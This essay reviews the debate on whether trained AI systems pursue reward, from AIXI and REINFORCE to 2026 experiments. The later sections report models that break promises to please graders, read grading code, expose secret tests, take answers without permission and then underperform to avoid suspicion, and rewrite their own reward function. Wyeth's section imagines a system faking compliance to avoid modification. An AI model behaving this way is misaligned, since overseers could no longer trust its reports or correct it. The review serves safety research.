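Designs based on AIXI are useful for language models only if those models share some of AIXI's faults. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, not by programming in the AIXI equation, and the trained model may have almost any aim that produces good scores. AIXI Labs nevertheless believes that reinforcement learning agents with long horizons, if they keep learning as they work, will converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It accepts that this claim needs more rigour, and it doesn't know how the convergence would happen or how close to AIXI the agents would get.

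The claim has several parts, and some can be true without the others. Suppose the cleaning robot is a trained neural network instead of an approximation of AIXI.

| Claim about the robot | What it would do | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It behaves as if maximising reward in training | Earns nearly as much reward as possible on its training tasks | High training scores |
| It has reward as its goal | Cleans differently if it comes to believe that the reward depends on something else | Behaviour that follows its beliefs about reward |
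| It would tamper with its reward if able | Covers the lens once it can do so safely | Interference with whatever computes or delivers the reward |

A robot with a strong habit of sweeping could have a near-perfect training record without any notion of reward. A robot that does pursue reward might not tamper with the camera, either because it plans only a few steps ahead or because it expects people to catch it. A robot that doesn't care about reward might still tamper with the camera, for example to stop further training from changing a goal it already has.

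### Turner's objection

A simple training rule called REINFORCE shows how reward could shape a system without becoming its goal, as Turner argued in his 2022 essay:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\alpha$ for the size of the adjustment, $r$ for the reward and $b$ for a running average of recent rewards. The last factor is the direction that makes action $a$ more likely in situation $s$. The rule makes the action more likely if the reward is above average and less likely if it is below. The network doesn't have to predict or represent $r$. AIXI, by contrast, calculates the expected reward of every action before it chooses one.

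This matters most for actions that the system has rarely tried. Suppose cleaning earns 0.8, covering the lens earns 1, and the robot covers the lens with probability $p$. If a single parameter controls the choice, the rule's average push towards covering the lens is proportional to $p(1-p)\times 0.2$. That is 0.05 when $p$ is one half, but 250,000 times smaller when $p$ is one in a million. At that probability, the robot has about a 90 per cent chance of never covering the lens in 100,000 attempts, and the rule can't strengthen an action that never happens. AIXI, by contrast, could decide to cover the lens without ever having tried it, as soon as it understood how cameras work.

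In a discussion of the essay, a commenter imagined a test of this in a small grid. The agent has an easy task near its starting point. Far away, an automatic device sets a row of buttons, and their final pattern determines the reward. In 99 episodes out of 100, the device sets the buttons according to whether the agent did the task, and in the remaining one it sets them at random. An agent that set the buttons itself could therefore get slightly more reward than one that only did the task.

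The commenter predicted that a system trained purely by gradient updates would do the task and never learn to use the buttons, as long as pressing them at random usually had bad results. He or she expected a sizeable share of agents that plan with a learned model of the grid to manipulate the buttons, and an agent designed to explore difficult games to do so even more often. Turner broadly agreed about the grid but doubted that the exploring agent would truly pursue reward in the cases his essay was about. He argued that an agent acquires its aims early, so if the reward button is hard to reach at that stage, the agent will not want to press it by the time it is clever enough to understand it.

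That argument depends on the order in which a system learns things. It fits an agent that knows nothing when training begins, but it fits a language model less well, because the model has read about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins and could try reasoning about them from the first task.

### Why Cohen and Wyeth expect systems to pursue reward

The interviewers on Hear This Idea presented Cohen with Turner's objection, using an analogy with dogs. A trainer who hands out treats teaches a dog to want them, but a breeder who keeps the best performer from each litter may get equally obedient dogs that know nothing about treats. Cohen replied that it would take tremendous evidence to persuade him that a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

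He also thinks the dispute is partly verbal. Where others say that a system just wants to win at chess, he says that it believes reward comes from winning at chess, and he means the same thing. He prefers his wording because it draws attention to how strongly such a system must be biased towards one idea of its goal. An assistant that has to learn on the job what its user wants can't have such a strong bias. It might treat the words "perfect, that's great" as evidence of success, and it could then interfere with what its microphone picks up.

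Human evolution seems to be a counterexample. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet most people don't aim to do that. Cohen answers that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser, and that humans are still evolving. Evolution can also test traits only in real lives, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can generate such situations and train the system on them in advance.

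This is also an answer to the arithmetic about untried actions. If the algorithm can simulate the robot covering the lens and predict a reward of 1, it can strengthen that action before the robot has touched the camera. But this answer applies only where developers train on simulated outcomes, and much of the reinforcement learning for language models scores only what the model wrote. Cohen concedes that if selection is poor and updates are far apart, the result may not be a reward maximiser in any meaningful sense.

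Replying to Turner in the discussion of *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth agrees that trained systems don't yet receive rewards throughout their operation as AIXI does. But developers want agents that work on a task for weeks and keep learning, and he expects them to update such agents many times along the way. A competent system could probably infer from the updates how well it was doing, and developers might also find it useful to show it the rewards directly. Such a system would have been trained to do what AIXI does by definition, although Wyeth still asks whether it would "listen" to the reward.

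A critic of AIXI Labs expects developers to be slow to abandon short training episodes, because people can judge a short, finished piece of work more easily than an open-ended one. If the critic is right, the kind of agent the convergence claim describes may stay rare for some time.

### How a system might come to pursue something else

Wyeth also describes how a very capable trained system might stop pursuing reward, or never have pursued it. Its developers might stop using rewards to update it after release, so that whatever it pursued in training no longer makes sense. It might reflect on itself in a new way, perhaps noticing that reward is just another part of physics, and stop caring about it. It could then keep earning reward only to avoid modification, until it saw a promising chance to act. Or it might always have preferred some proxy that happened to match reward until a new year,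 a new president or a bizarre prompt made the two differ.

Wyeth has become less worried about sudden reflection, and especially about hidden proxies, after discussions with Cohen. Developers reward these systems across a very wide range of tasks and through several changes of circumstance. Wyeth asks why a new date would upset a system's goal but not its abilities. Cohen makes a similar argument about a game-playing agent that has always found a star at the right-hand edge of the screen. He argues that when the star moves to the left, a rational agent tries either the star or the edge, sees whether it gets a reward, and corrects itself.

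One objection to this argument is that experience corrects mistaken beliefs more reliably than mistaken goals. If the robot misjudges how slippery a floor is, it falls over and learns, whatever its goal. If its goal is floors that merely look clean, only a reward could correct it. A system's abilities can therefore survive a change that separates its goal from reward, particularly if the rewards stop once it is deployed. Continual learning would restore the correction, so Wyeth's optimism about proxies depends on his forecast. He says that he remains confused about parts of this, and that statements about AIXI will at best hold for real systems only in the limit.

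### When training should favour reward-seeking

Some researchers have tried to replace these arguments with calculations. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when reinforcement learning selects for reward-seeking, in which a system reasons about reward, and when it selects for behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In the model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely.

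Suppose an AI system is trained for 100,000 steps. If those steps cover ten tasks, a habit that works on only one of them gets about 10,000 steps of practice. If they cover 10,000 tasks, it gets about ten. Reasoning about what will earn a reward can help with every task, so it can benefit from all 100,000 steps.

In the toy model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is diverse enough. If starting probability and training diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking wins and where it loses is roughly a straight line. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability can therefore be offset by multiplying the diversity by about the same factor.

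*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research and co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper calls the framework Trait Selection Decomposition and checks it on real training runs. Apollo Research presents such measurements as a shared basis for testing the qualitative arguments that now dominate the discussion. Wyeth's appeal to broad training is one such argument.

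The toy model concerns whether reward becomes a system's goal, and it makes Wyeth's appeal more specific. But honestly trying to do what the user asked is a general strategy too, just as seeking reward is. As long as the grader, the process that scores the system's outputs, rewards exactly what the user wanted, both strategies earn the same and the variety of tasks favors neither. Reward-seeking earns more on tasks where the grader makes mistakes, so the quality of the graders may matter as much as the variety of the tasks.

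### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether real models pursue reward as a goal. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they changed those beliefs and checked whether the model's behaviour changed too.

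Højmark and colleagues trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treated the grader's preference as a fact. They didn't simply state the preference in a prompt, because capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test. They also had to rule out the possibility that a model was adopting the preference for users' sake. For example, a model that learns that its grader likes single quotation marks in computer code may infer that users like them too.

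They therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, while another copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of programs that use single quotation marks, the measure is

$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader: single, leadership: double})-\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader: double, leadership: single})$$

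where $\operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader. A change in $\Delta$ during training is therefore better evidence than its level at any one time.

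They then examined four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a single OpenAI o3 training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies with different beliefs and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the models increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on, whether the conflict was with users, the leadership or an invented European law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short programming problems, but mixed on realistic programming exercises and on coding tasks that posed a moral dilemma.

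Another test replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. In each condition, the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise when the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise when the grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
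|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | About 4.2 |

In one example, the late model recalled that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader's tests would fail if it kept its word, so it made the promise and broke it. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. The late model's 87 per cent was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, when it already behaved as if the grader rewarded finishing the task. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

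This is good evidence that reward can become a goal during an ordinary training run, in the sense that beliefs about the grader cause the behaviour. It doesn't show that reward is the model's final goal, since the definition also covers a model that pleases graders to protect some other aim. It also isn't evidence about tampering, because the measure compares how much the model obeys different authorities, not whether it tries to control the grader. OpenAI's current models are several generations past o3, and safety training might have changed the result. But Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may only teach a reward-seeker what graders reward in particular settings.

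They also cite Anthropic's findings on newer models. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, including in cases where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during training, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, which is direct evidence that the representation had been helping it earn reward.

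The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect didn't appear. This was one person's project for a training course, and the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs, or Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too limited. The result is still evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers makes a model seek reward.

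### Models that set their own reward

Højmark and colleagues left the reward outside the model's control, but in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) also tested models that set their own reward. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, classify film reviews and summarise news stories under three conditions. In the first, the reward was an external score. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

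Their theory predicts that self-grading will displace honest work. If tampering always brings a reward of 1 and honest work brings at most $r_{\text{task}}$, then each step of honest work earns the agent at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$ less than tampering would. This holds however heavily the agent discounts the future, so a model doesn't need a long horizon to favour grading itself, though it may need one to justify a test that sacrifices immediate reward.

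The results mostly fit how the ideal agent would behave. When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, it soon gave itself about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. With an external reward, its accuracy was about 0.20, which is still low, partly because the score measures word overlap with a reference summary. Llama's grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when they set its reward and by 0.55 when they had no effect, so overconfidence explains much of the gap and control of the reward explains the rest. But inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews, and Mistral still got three quarters of its sums right while inflating its grades.

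The experiment is evidence about whether models behave as if maximising reward in training. It is weak evidence about their goals, because REINFORCE, the training rule Africa and Ting used, can produce the same behaviour in a model that has no concept of reward. Each high grade brings a high reward, so the rule makes high grades more likely. The models were overconfident before training, so they would have written high grades often from the start, whereas a robot might never cover its lens by chance. The models also didn't have to seize anything, because their grade was the reward by design.

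Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a still smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, rate its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Training strengthened the answers that the model rated above others to the same prompt, but didn't directly reward it for giving higher ratings. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, and got 60 somewhat different personalities. Some claimed human feelings, one type was a party loyalist, and others produced strings of hyphenated words.

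One version learned to describe its answers as deserving "a full Band 10/10", which looks like an attempt to influence the rating. The others don't look much like AIXI. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and each personality may just be a style the model happened to rate highly early in that run. The work still illustrates Turner's point that the same training process can produce very different dispositions.

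### From cheating to tampering

Most evidence about current AI agents concerns cheating on tasks. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report in which the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is evidence against a simple version of the convergence claim, in which every gain in capability makes models pursue reward more at the user's expense.

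A low rate of cheating is weaker evidence about a model's goals. A model that aimed to do what its users intended would rarely cheat, but so would a reward-seeker that recognised the test and expected the evaluator to penalise cheating. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed the grader valued honesty.

A high rate would also be ambiguous, because a model may have learned one narrow trick, such as telling the test software to skip difficult tests, without pursuing reward in general. Højmark and colleagues did find a link between cheating and reward-seeking in models that others had trained to cheat. For one choice of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

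Some models have gone beyond cheating on a task, which leaves the reward process intact, and have targeted the evaluation itself. Højmark and colleagues report that o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of samples on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. METR, an evaluation organisation, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to expose a task's secret tests. A Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

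The Mythos case resembles the patient agent that hides what it can do, but the model was still trying to get a good result on one task. Reading a grader or stealing its answers also leaves the grader intact. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* reports behaviour closer to what is predicted for AIXI. After training on a series of easier exploits, a model rewrote its own reward function in a small fraction of trials. So a trained system can tamper with its reward code when that code is easy to reach. Cohen's argument also requires the agent to foresee that people will undo the change and to take control of them first, and none of these experiments tested for that.
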